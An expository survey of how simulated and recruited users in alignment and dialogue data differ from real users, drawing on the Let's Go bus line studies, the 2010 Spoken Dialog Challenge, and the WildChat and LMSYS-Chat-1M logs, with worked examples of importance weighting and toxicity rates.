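# Simulated users in alignment data and how their requests differ from real ones

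## Who writes the user's side of alignment data, and how a difference is measured

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on conversations, and they test it on more conversations. This material, which consists of requests, answers, and judgments about which answers are good, is called alignment data. The user's side of these conversations often comes from a paid annotator completing an assignment or from another language model, rather than from someone with a need of their own.

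Simulated users are cheap and quick, and they let developers avoid the privacy problems of reading real conversations. But they may ask for different things than real users do, or ask in a different way. For example, a simulated customer may give every detail at once when a real one would forget the order number, or stay polite when a real one would lose patience. An assistant could then do well in training and in tests but still fail the people it was built for. How much this matters depends partly on how training uses the requests.

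### Where requests enter training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions often appear in lists.

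Developers then usually train the model to imitate good responses to example requests. Next they use preference data, each item of which contains a request, two or more answers, and a judgment of which answer is better. They can use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, or to train the assistant directly. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own answers to requests from a stored set, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from the reward model or, as the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, from a program that checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests.

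All of these steps need many requests. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which most later recipes were modeled on, used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 requests for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, but only about 10,000 requests for reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

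The mathematics of the reinforcement learning step shows why the mix of requests matters. Training looks for the assistant π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a request from the dataset, y is the answer that π writes to it, and r is the reward. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀, and β sets its strength. E stands for an average, and the average runs over the requests in the dataset. If angry requests make up 2% of the dataset, they carry 2% of the weight, whatever their share among the people who later use the product. A kind of request that the dataset lacks carries no weight at all.

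Imitation training depends on the requests in a different way. Developers commonly compute the loss, the error that training reduces, only on the assistant's words and mask out the user's, as the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes for an NVIDIA model. The assistant therefore does not learn to write requests, but the user's turns still serve as context and determine which situations it is trained to respond to.

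*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, isolates the effect of the requests unusually well. It ran reinforcement learning on the requests from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset that crowdworkers wrote requests in for the AI company Anthropic. It discarded the dataset's answers and labels and used a separate reward model for all the scoring. Training on the unfiltered requests still made the model noticeably worse at other things, especially coding.

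In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested the same dependence on a larger scale, using real users' requests for both training and testing. They divided WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models, by period, type of user and place. For each pairing, they trained one model on a mismatched slice and another on the slice that supplied the test requests, then had GPT-4o judge the two models' answers. Models trained on earlier months lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Across user groups and across places, the mismatched model lost about 88% and won no more than 2%. These last figures probably overstate the effect of requests alone, because the training data also included each slice's answers, which different OpenAI models had written, so requests and answers changed together.

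Not every mismatch between simulated and real requests is harmful. Lambert advises that the best requests resemble the tasks the model will face, but also reports that Tülu 3 kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone. Developers have good reasons to include more hard or rare requests in training than users send. Test requests need to match real ones much more closely, because people use the failure rate on test conversations to predict the failure rate in use.

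### Four sources of user turns

A user turn is one message from the user's side of a conversation. It can come from a real user, who uses a system for their own purposes and not because a study or an employer asked them to, or from a role-player, someone recruited or paid to act as a user, usually with a written task. Datasets built from either tend to be labeled "human data", which doesn't distinguish between them.

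Models write the rest of the user's side. A synthetic prompt is a single request that a model wrote. A user simulator is a program that produces the user's turns through a whole conversation, and today it is nearly always a language model. Most are prompted simulators, which are ordinary assistant models instructed to act like a user. A few are user language models, which developers have trained on recorded user turns to write like users.

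In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one request and one answer, so the assistant's answer has no influence on the next request. When a simulator plays the user through a whole conversation, each answer affects the simulator's next message. If the simulator never objects to a wrong answer, training leaves out the situations in which a user does object.

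Simulated users are now common in alignment data. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model meant to act as an agent on a user's own device. Its developers say real data is difficult to collect at scale, so they generated personas to stand in for future users, gave them email, messaging and calendar histories, and produced training conversations from these. Other developers choose a mix of real and simulated users. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open family of models trained with example answers, then preference pairs, then reinforcement learning. The data table that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces from it lists 302,406 WildChat items, which come from real users, among about 2.1 million example answers. The preference data in the same table include 5,000 multi-turn items labelled "Self-Talk" and another 5,000 labelled "Synthetic Context".

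### Difficulty, adversarialness and emotional content

Difficulty here means how likely a competent assistant is to fail a request. A request can be difficult because the task is hard, such as a proof or a bug that spans six files, or because the assistant has to work out what the person wants. "Make it like the other one" may take two minutes if the assistant knows what "it" and "the other one" are. Simulated users could easily match real users on hard tasks but miss the difficulty of working out what a request means, since whoever invents a request already knows.

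Researchers can measure difficulty by how often a model succeeds. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with recruited people on the same tasks. Because the tasks were the same, the extra difficulty must lie in how the people asked and replied. When requests have no clear success or failure, researchers can give two sets of requests to the same model and score its answers, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-4. Lower scores then suggest harder requests. But a model that declines a dangerous request may also score low on helpfulness, even if the request wasn't difficult.

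Adversarialness is how far a request tries to make the assistant produce something it should not. Researchers usually measure it with labels from human readers or with classifiers, programs that flag text as toxic or unsafe. Because a classifier processes only the wording of a request, it can flag a novelist's murder scene and miss a patient effort to coax out password-stealing code that contains no rude words. Seegmiller and Preum object more broadly that such tools, which earlier work applied to the complexity, toxicity and topic of requests, detect change only in properties that someone thought to label beforehand.

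Emotional content is feeling that a request expresses or that drives it, such as anger, distress or attachment. It can be measured with a word list or, with more effort, by human rating. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 16,000 real sessions with AI agents for phrases in which users correct the assistant, a behaviour that often accompanies frustration but is not the same thing. The word list found corrections in 38.7% of the sessions with several user turns, and in 2.0% of those with only one, where the assistant had not yet said anything to correct. Most of the hits in single-turn sessions are presumably false alarms. An error of that size matters little for a figure of 38.7%, but it would outnumber the real cases of something rare, like despair. Word lists also miss people who are upset but write calmly.

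Some researchers now have a language model describe each user's behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) does this under six headings, including how fully the user specifies a request and in what emotional tone. This covers more than a word list does, but the results depend on what one model detects.

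### Two ways to miss, and what reweighting can repair

A set of simulated users can show behaviour that real users rarely show, or miss behaviour that they do show. Mehri and colleagues call the first fault low precision and the second low recall. They take the terms from work on image generators. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) wanted to distinguish a program that draws perfect digits but only some of the ten from one that draws all ten badly. A single similarity score can rate the two programs the same.

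To see how low recall affects a test, suppose that requests come in three non-overlapping kinds, and that an assistant fails 5% of complete requests, 20% of incomplete ones and 30% of angry ones. Suppose also that simulated and real users differ only in how often they make each kind of request.

| Kind of request (invented figures) | Failure rate | Share, simulated users | Share, real users | Real share ÷ simulated share |
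|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5% | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Incomplete | 20% | 8% | 30% | 3.75 |
| Angry | 30% | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| All requests | | 6.7% fail | 12% fail | |

The simulated test predicts that the assistant will fail one request in fifteen, but in use it fails nearly one in eight. Both columns describe the same assistant, and it handles each kind of request the same way in both.

Someone who knows the real share of each request type can correct the forecast without running new conversations. Suppose 1,000 simulated conversations contain 45 failures on complete requests, 16 on incomplete ones and 6 on angry ones. Multiplying each count by the ratio in the last column gives 30, 60 and 30, for a total of 120 failures, which matches the true rate of 12%. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and the same weights can be used in a training objective.

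Now suppose that the simulator never gets angry and produces 92% complete requests and 8% incomplete ones. The raw failure rate is 6.2%. Weighting gives the complete and incomplete requests their proper contributions, 3 and 6 points, but the total is only 9% because there are no angry conversations to weight. Rescaling the two remaining kinds gives 10%, which is still too low. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result that the weighted average error equals the true error if the training data contain every kind of case that occurs in use, and is below it for any model if some kind is missing.

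Coverage is whether a dataset contains the kinds of request that real users make, regardless of their proportions. The definitions of Sajjadi and colleagues can be used to measure coverage separately from proportions. Adding up the smaller of the two shares for each kind in the table gives an overlap of 60 + 8 + 2, or 70%. But the simulated users' maximum recall is 100%, because they make every kind of request that real users make. If they made no angry requests, it would fall to 90%. Mehri and colleagues use "low recall" more loosely, to include both kinds that are too rare and kinds that are absent. Reweighting can correct only the first problem.

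Even then, the correction has limits. In the 1,000 conversations, 20 angry ones account for a quarter of the corrected total, and one more or one fewer failure among them changes the forecast by half a percentage point. The method also assumes that simulated angry requests are as hard to handle as real ones. If the simulator only adds an exclamation mark to an ordinary request, the weights are applied to the wrong failure rate.

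A model may still generalise to kinds of cases missing from its training data. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers on points from two squares of a four-square grid and tested them on all four. In one version of the problem the reweighted classifier handled the unseen squares well, and in the other it failed completely. The two versions could not be distinguished using the training squares alone. They propose adding a few real examples from the missing region directly to the training data, which for an assistant means finding some real users.

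Lv and colleagues, several of whom worked at the electronics company Xiaomi, found in *PersonaForge* that 75.9% of their 16,000 real sessions had more than one user turn. The training data for Xiaomi's deployed assistant contained only single-turn requests, a gap in coverage that reweighting the data could not have fixed.

### What else can produce a difference

Comparisons between stand-ins and real users are usually confounded, most obviously by topic. If annotators write about recipes and holidays while real users ask about broken code, a comparison of how difficult their requests are will reflect the difference in topic. Mehri and colleagues control for topic by extracting the goal from each real conversation and giving it to the simulator.

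The assistant is harder to hold constant. People correct an assistant that makes mistakes and get impatient with one that repeats itself, so the same users show more frustration with a weaker assistant. Mehri and colleagues had all their simulators talk to the same recent model, but the real users in their comparison had talked to older OpenAI models. This difference in assistants may explain some of the gap they measure.

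In the sample of WildChat requests that Seegmiller and Preum read closely, later requests tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, while earlier ones tended to be more casual and exploratory. Comparing older real requests with newer simulated ones therefore mixes changes over time with differences between real and simulated users.

The measured difference also depends on which real users end up in the data. WildChat's contributors consented to the use of their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Half of the sessions in *PersonaForge* came from users of an internally deployed assistant who had opted in. People who know that researchers may read their conversations probably leave some things out, and private distress seems likely to be one of them. If so, these records understate emotional content among real users, and a simulated user that matches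 them may still be too calm. Heavy users also distort the data by sending the same template repeatedly.

Even two samples of real users will differ for all these reasons. Mehri and colleagues therefore match each real conversation with one from a different real user who had a similar goal, and also measure the difference between those two. This gives them a baseline for judging how much simulated users differ from real ones, which few other comparisons have.

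## Paid callers and real callers on the Pittsburgh bus line

A telephone service in Pittsburgh let researchers compare recruited and real users on the same subject matter with the same assistant. Carnegie Mellon University's Let's Go service gave out bus times at night and on weekends, when no one at the local transit agency was answering the phones. It opened to the public in March 2005. In its first year it took about 40 calls on a weeknight and 60 on a weekend night, according to Raux, Bohus and colleagues in *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*. It was far simpler than a modern assistant. A speech recognizer turned the caller's words into text, and a program with a fixed plan asked for a departure point, a destination and a time, checked each one with the caller, and read out a bus time.

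Researchers at the time mostly tested such systems on students or colleagues who had tasks to complete. *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests and long-term pilot* (Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen, 2006) compared tests of this kind with 30 months of real use of another bus timetable system. Help requests, interruptions and silences all differed significantly between the tests and real use, but real use also differed significantly between its early and later months. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) made a more closely controlled comparison, in which recruited and real callers used the same version of Let's Go. The researchers surveyed 15 published experiments and copied the usual laboratory procedure.

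### Thirty-nine recruited callers and the public

The role-players were 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh, all native speakers of American English. Each came to the lab, practiced with the system for two minutes, and then called it from a landline to complete three tasks, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7 p.m. The instructions showed places on a map and times as pictures so that callers would choose their own words. Callers received the same pay whether or not they succeeded. They were meant to make a separate call for each task, and the researchers dropped calls that covered several, which left 102. The public supplied 200 calls over four days.

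Nearly all the measurements came automatically from the system's logs. They covered the length of calls and turns, what callers did in each turn, how fast they spoke, and how often they interrupted, pressed keys or asked for help. A call counted as complete if the system collected enough information to search its timetable and told the caller the result, even if it was wrong.

Recruited callers took more turns than real callers and used more words per turn. They also gave more yes-or-no answers and said fewer things that the system could not classify. They completed 80.7% of their calls, while real callers completed 67%. Real callers interrupted, asked for help and used the keypad more, and they spoke more slowly.

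When the system asked "What can I do for you?", most real callers named a bus route, while recruited callers often started with a place. Many real callers already knew which bus they wanted and only needed to know when it was coming. All three laboratory tasks involved planning a journey, so the experiment left out one of the most common reasons for calling.

Paid and real callers did not differ significantly on other measures, including how often they supplied information, how many questions the system asked, and the recognizer's confidence scores. Ai and colleagues conclude that the dialogues were similar in structure. That seems a little generous, since yes-or-no answers and unclassifiable turns did differ, and samples of this size can easily miss a moderate difference. They also compared real users' weekday and weekend calls, which gives a rough baseline for differences among real users,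 and found no significant difference on any measure.

With 102 and 200 calls, the 13.7-point difference in completion rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 24 points. Completion was also an imperfect measure of success. When Raux and colleagues checked a sample of the public's completed calls by hand, only 79% had succeeded. The laboratory tasks were not especially easy, though. One of them required a change of buses, which the system couldn't plan, and recruited callers still had the higher completion rate.

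### Patience, noise and worry

Ai and colleagues suggest that recruited callers were more patient and tried harder to finish. They also suggest that these callers spoke faster because they sat in a quiet room, while a real caller might be standing in the street or worrying about missing a bus.

There is good evidence that the public and laboratory callers were in different surroundings. The first turn contained only background noise in 20% of the public's calls, compared with 2% of the laboratory calls. A difference in patience is harder to establish. Longer calls could reflect more patience, but planning a journey may also take more talking than asking about a known route.

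Ai and colleagues counted interruptions from the logs, so some of the public's apparent impatience may have been background noise, such as traffic or a television. In a separate set of 102 real calls that Raux and colleagues examined by hand, the system had cut itself off by mistake in 52%, usually because it took a noise or a murmured "uh-huh" for an interruption.

No one measured worry in either group. *Let's Go Public!*, by Raux, Langner and Bohus, does report frustration among callers in the first weeks of public service. One of the researchers listened to 593 turns for sighs, swearing and changes of tone, and marked 11.5% of them as frustrated. Nearly a third of the calls in that sample had at least one such turn. The recruited callers' turns have no comparable labels, so the emotional content of the two groups' calls can't be compared directly. The comparison doesn't cover adversarialness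 either, and a bus timetable offers little to misuse.

The differences mattered for design, whatever their cause. Callers who often interrupt and often need help should get short help messages. The Let's Go team had learned this from the public, who tended to start talking as soon as the system said "Sorry, I didn't catch that" and so missed the advice that followed. The team removed the apology, shortened the messages and added more specific advice, such as asking the caller to speak louder. The system then understood the caller's next attempt after 24.1% of failed turns, up from 19.8%.

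### The Spoken Dialog Challenge

In 2010 the bus line hosted a competition that tested whether recruited callers could at least pick out the best system. Black, Burger and colleagues describe it in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*. Four teams built systems for the same task. In the controlled test, most of the callers were speech researchers from around the world. A website gave them journeys to ask about, again mostly in pictures, and each caller tried every system twice. One system had connection problems and completed few calls, so the organizers left it out of the live test. The other three answered the public's calls that July and August, taking turns in two-day blocks.

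Black and colleagues did not name the teams behind the systems, but the call counts and success rates in the teams' own papers identify them. The table gives the share of calls that ended with a correct answer, which the organizers judged by hand this time. It also gives the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the recognizer's output divided by the number of words the caller spoke.

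| System | Completed, researchers calling | Completed, public calling | Word error rate, researchers | Word error rate, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (the existing Let's Go) | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Cambridge University | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| AT&T | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

All three systems did worse with the public than with researchers. The controlled test had fewer than 100 calls per system, so only Cambridge's drop is clearly larger than chance would produce. The change of leader also looks real, because Cambridge led AT&T by 15 points among researchers and trailed it by 7 among the public, and each gap is about two and a half standard errors. A team that relied on the controlled test would have installed Cambridge's system, which served the public worse than AT&T's.

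### How the Cambridge system lost its lead

According to the hand labels, Cambridge's extra failures came from calls that ended without any information, which made up about 1% of researchers' calls and 14% of the public's, and from false statements that the bus did not run or that the system did not cover it, which occurred in none of the researchers' calls and 18% of the public's. Wrong timetables were less common with the public, at between 3% and 4% of calls, compared with about 9% for researchers.

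Mishearing a route or stop can easily lead to a false "no bus" answer, and Black and colleagues attribute much of the variation in live results to recognition errors. When researchers called, the Cambridge and AT&T recognizers had almost the same error rate, and Cambridge completed more calls. When the public called, Cambridge's error rate rose by nearly 15 percentage points and AT&T's by about eight. Carnegie Mellon's system had live error and completion rates close to Cambridge's.

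The two designs probably explain much of this. *Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge*, by Thomson, Yu and colleagues, describes the Cambridge system, which the team had tried out on a user simulator. Callers could give any piece of information at any point, so its recognizer had to handle a wide range of responses at every turn. AT&T's system asked for one item at a time and could recognize only answers to that question and a few commands such as "go back". Black and colleagues suggest that the researchers' way of speaking may have depended less on how a system prompted them. If so, the open design did little harm in the controlled test but hurt performance considerably in public use.

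An earlier experiment on the same line supports part of this account. In 2005 Raux and colleagues gave real callers different opening questions, with about 1,000 calls for each. When the system asked for a bus number or departure place, it could not understand 32.2% of first replies. When it asked "What can I do for you?", the share rose to 52.9%. The completion rate barely changed, but this system went back to the narrower question after two failures.

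Cambridge's speech recognizer made many errors in the live test, even though Thomson and colleagues had trained it partly on 87.5 hours of real calls to Let's Go. Its word error rate was 42.5%, compared with 28% on calls from 2005 that they had held back for testing. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the people in the recordings had been talking to Carnegie Mellon's system, which led them through most of the call question by question. Callers may well have answered Cambridge's system differently.

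Unreliable connections are another possible explanation. The Cambridge system ran in Europe, and Black and colleagues report that connections there were sometimes less reliable than those within the United States. They don't say whether this affected the sound.

### How much was due to role-playing

Neither study isolates the effect of acting out someone else's task, because recruited callers also had quieter surroundings and nothing at stake. Those in the 2010 test were mostly experts on the technology who did not know Pittsburgh.

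In both studies, recruited callers made longer calls and used more words per turn than real callers. On AT&T's system, for example, researchers averaged 154 seconds per call and 2.25 words per turn, while real callers averaged 126 seconds and 1.63 words. Unfamiliarity with the city can't fully explain the difference, because the 2007 recruits came from a university in Pittsburgh. Expertise can't fully explain it either if those recruits were mostly laypeople, which seems likely.

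The 2010 results also cast doubt on the earlier finding that recognition was about equally good for both groups. Ai and colleagues based that finding only on the recognizer's own confidence scores and rejections, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from them. The challenge organizers had every call transcribed by hand and found that all three systems made more errors with the public than with paid callers.

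Noise must account for some of those errors. In the first weeks of public service, the word error rate was 68%, while Raux and colleagues had measured 17% for native speakers and 43% for non-native speakers with the same recognition engine under more controlled conditions. People called from the street or from rooms with loud televisions and crying babies. But the effects of noise and behavior are hard to separate. The system made more errors when callers got frustrated, spoke loudly or over-pronounced their words, and its errors gave callers a reason to do all three.

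AT&T's system gave wrong timetables in about 16 of every 100 calls from researchers, but in six of every 100 from the public. Local people may have noticed when the system got a stop wrong, which would be difficult for someone in another country working from a map. Part of the difference could also come from the labeling, because the organizers knew which journey each researcher was supposed to ask about but had to infer from the call what a member of the public wanted.

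The completion rates are also hard to compare because only the real callers had a bus to catch. A real caller may hang up because the bus has arrived, and both studies count that as a failure.

In the 2010 live test, AT&T's system used a statistical technique that had worked well in laboratory studies. It kept a list of possible answers instead of relying on the speech recognizer's best guess, and multiplied the evidence for each by a prior, an advance estimate of how likely callers were to give that answer. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, Williams found that this improved accuracy for bus routes and dates but reduced it for locations and times. Programming errors caused some of the loss, and for locations, so did a poor match between the prior and callers' actual answers.

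The team had records of earlier calls but chose not to use them, to see whether it could estimate demand by counting bus stops. Downtown, with 17 stops, got a prior of 0.018, while the airport, with one, got 0.00079. The evidence from the speech recognizer therefore had to be roughly 23 times as strong for "airport" as for "downtown" before the system would prefer "airport", even though callers requested the airport very often.

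## Public records of real conversations: WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Carnegie Mellon's researchers could compare paid callers with the public because they ran the bus information line and kept the recordings. The companies that run today's assistants also keep their users' conversations but publish almost none of them, so outside researchers studying what real users write mostly rely on two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both came from free chat sites that researchers set up in 2023. Other projects have since used these logs, for instance by training models on WildChat's user turns to simulate users.

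### How the logs came about

Researchers at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built WildChat by putting two chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Visitors needed no account and paid nothing, but first had to agree to let the researchers collect and share their conversations. Each record includes the text, time, model, country and a hash of the visitor's IP address, a scrambled code that stays the same as long as the address does. Collection continued after the first release until July 2025, bringing the total to 4,804,190 conversations, according to the dataset card for *WildChat-4.8M-Full*.

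LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where visitors could talk to one language model, or send the same message to two and vote on the answers. This site was also free and required no registration, and visitors gave consent by accepting its terms of use. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 IP addresses, between April and August 2023. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model from the site's default model family. The public release has no timestamps or user identifiers, as *RAW* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether similar requests came from many people or from one.

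### Real requests beside written ones

WildChat compares its first million conversations with LMSYS-Chat-1M and four smaller datasets. An OpenAI model wrote the requests in Alpaca. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote those in Dolly, which the comparison treats as expert-written, and volunteers wrote those in Open Assistant. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish, mostly through a browser extension. The last column gives the share of user turns that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise harmful.

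| Dataset | Conversations | User turns per conversation | Tokens per user turn | Languages | Flagged user turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (model-written) | 52,002 | 1.0 | 20 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Dolly (expert-written) | 15,011 | 1.0 | 110 | 1 | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant (crowdsourced) | 46,283 | 2.3 | 33 | 11 | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT (users' own selection) | 94,145 | 3.5 | 94 | 41 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 70 | 65 | 3.08% |
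| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 2.5 | 296 | 68 | 6.05% |

The classifier flags almost nothing in the model-written and expert-written sets. Alpaca's 0.01% is about five requests. Testing an assistant only on these two sets would include almost no requests for erotica or abuse, and reweighting the data can't fill that gap.

ShareGPT shows that requests from real users can still be an unrepresentative sample. People wrote them for their own purposes, yet the classifier flagged a smaller share of them than of Open Assistant's. Users chose which conversations to share, and few people publish one that embarrasses them. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) found that ShareGPT also leans more heavily than WildChat toward explanations, information retrieval and code generation, and attributes this to the same choice.

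Some of the table's other figures are less reliable than they look. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while the WildChat paper counts 65 in the same data, presumably because it used a different language detector. Request lengths in WildChat also vary enormously around the average, since some people paste in whole documents. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 595 words per request in a sample from the larger release.

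Real logs contain many easy requests, and long requests are not necessarily difficult. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score LMSYS requests from 1 to 10 for how well they would test a model's problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. When users voted between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5, GPT-4 won 52% of comparisons on 50 high-scoring requests but only 22% on 50 low-scoring ones. A log like this therefore has to be filtered to make a demanding test, and the filtered requests no longer represent what people send.

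### Toxicity rates and the classifiers behind them

The 6.05% figure for WildChat is the share of user turns that OpenAI's classifier flagged as toxic. Detoxify, an open-source alternative, flagged 8.12%. The two often disagreed about which turns were toxic. At least one of them flagged about 10.5% of user turns, but both flagged only about 3.7%, so the rate nearly triples if one flag is enough to count a turn as toxic.

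There is no fixed way to convert one classifier's flag rate into another's either. *sharetrawl*, a collection of chats apparently found through public share links, includes scores for nearly two million turns. Detoxify flagged 1.69% of them, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 4.80%. A newer OpenAI classifier flagged 2.79% of the turns it covered, about 1.4 million. Detoxify flagged a larger share than OpenAI's classifier among WildChat's user turns but a smaller share here, although the difference in coverage may explain part of this.

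Counting conversations instead of turns gives a higher rate, because one flagged message from either side marks the whole conversation. Zheng and colleagues report that OpenAI's classifier flagged 5% of LMSYS conversations, compared with the 3.08% of user turns in the table. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes filtered WildChat releases that leave out every conversation flagged as toxic. The filter removed nearly a fifth of the first million conversations and 1.54 million, about a third, of the larger release. The standard version of WildChat therefore lacks most of the adversarial requests in the full log.

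Classifiers also miss harmful messages. Zheng and colleagues collected 110 messages that OpenAI's classifier had passed, most of which the researchers judged harmful, such as a request for a story about rape. On a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the next version of OpenAI's classifier scored 0.36 on this set and GPT-4 scored 0.71. The set is hard for OpenAI's classifier because an earlier version had passed every message in it, so these scores don't measure its general accuracy, but they support the researchers' view that the true rate of harmful content in the log is above 5%.

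Sexual content appears in 62% of the LMSYS conversations that the classifier flagged, and self-harm in under 2%. A toxicity rate is therefore a rough guide to how often users are adversarial, since it also counts people who ask for an erotic story from a model that readily writes one.

The rate also varied greatly with the model. Users' messages were flagged in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B and in 23% of those with Vicuna-33B, a larger version of the same model. People looking for explicit material may have found that the larger version wrote it better, or a few of them may have used it very heavily. It is hard to tell which because the release doesn't include user identifiers.

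### Who came to the free sites

Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as a record of people evaluating models, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than WildChat, and considers WildChat closer to real needs. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, and reports that adversarial and explicit requests tend to come early in them. Someone who sends a riddle to test a model has a purpose of their own but, like a role-player, doesn't need the answer.

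Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some people used WildChat to hide activity that OpenAI disallows, because OpenAI could not then ban these users' own IP addresses. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that the site lacked the usual message limits, and that its users may have included people with little money or in countries where ChatGPT is banned. These explanations are plausible, but nobody surveyed the users, and the logs don't record why anyone chose the site.

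Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, checked how unusual WildChat's users were by comparing them with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They had a language model label the subject of each conversation. Among the least active users of each service, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. Travel and shopping together made up 1.2% in WildChat and 4.9% in Copilot. WildChat's users as a whole were closer in subject matter to Copilot's most active users than to its occasional ones.

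Copilot is not a neutral standard because it was attached to a search engine and people used it like one. Looking up simple facts accounted for about 50–60% of its conversations during the study. Requests also varied by setting on the comparison site that LMSYS had started, where Miroyan and colleagues added a tab for models with web search in March 2025. Requests in that tab leaned toward facts and help with decisions, while those in the ordinary tab leaned toward programming, problem-solving and creative writing.

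A few people can also dominate a log. When Mireshghallah and colleagues sampled WildChat at random, story writing was the most common task, but explanations came first when they took only one conversation per IP address. Training on the raw log would therefore give a few prolific users far more weight than everyone else.

Repeated templates are a bigger problem, especially in WildChat's later years. Suh and colleagues removed every English conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the data. This left 301,396 of 474,405 conversations in the first release and 247,830 of 1,016,665 in the material that the larger release added, a loss of 76% in the added material. The filter probably removes some ordinary requests too, since a phrase like "I want you to act as a" is seven words long. A fixed threshold of 100 also catches more in a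 larger collection. But exact duplicates rose as well, from 1.4% of the first release to 10.3% of the larger one.

Hicke and Tomlinson found large spikes in traffic late in the data, which they traced to identical templates for jobs such as translation and picking out names in text. The number of distinct IP addresses jumped at the same time, so keeping one conversation per address would not remove this traffic. They ended their analysis at September 2024 to avoid most of it. The senders presumably had a use for the answers, but researchers can learn little about how people write to an assistant from a program that submits the same instruction thousands of times.

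### The companies' own figures

OpenAI began publishing figures on its traffic in September 2025 with *How people are using ChatGPT*. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applies OpenAI's categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian IP addresses and compares the results with OpenAI's worldwide figures. The "self-expression" category covers greetings and small talk, relationships and personal reflection, and games and role-play.

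| Kind of request | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Asks the assistant to produce something | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asks for information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Topic: practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Topic: writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Topic: self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

WildChat differs most from ChatGPT in what people want the assistant to do. Three-quarters of WildChat requests are for a finished product, such as a translation or a piece of code, while ChatGPT's users ask for information or advice slightly more often than for a product. Practical guidance is also half as common in WildChat. A test built from WildChat would therefore contain too few conversations in which someone is working out what to do.

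The difference in work use is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues found that the work-related share of WildChat conversations ranged from 40.9% in the United Kingdom to 83.8% in China, with the United States at 51.0%. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that work fell from 51.6% of consumer ChatGPT requests to 32.2%. The American work share in WildChat is thus close to ChatGPT's at the start of that series but far above its current share. Timing could also explain the small gap in writing, since *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports a similar decline.

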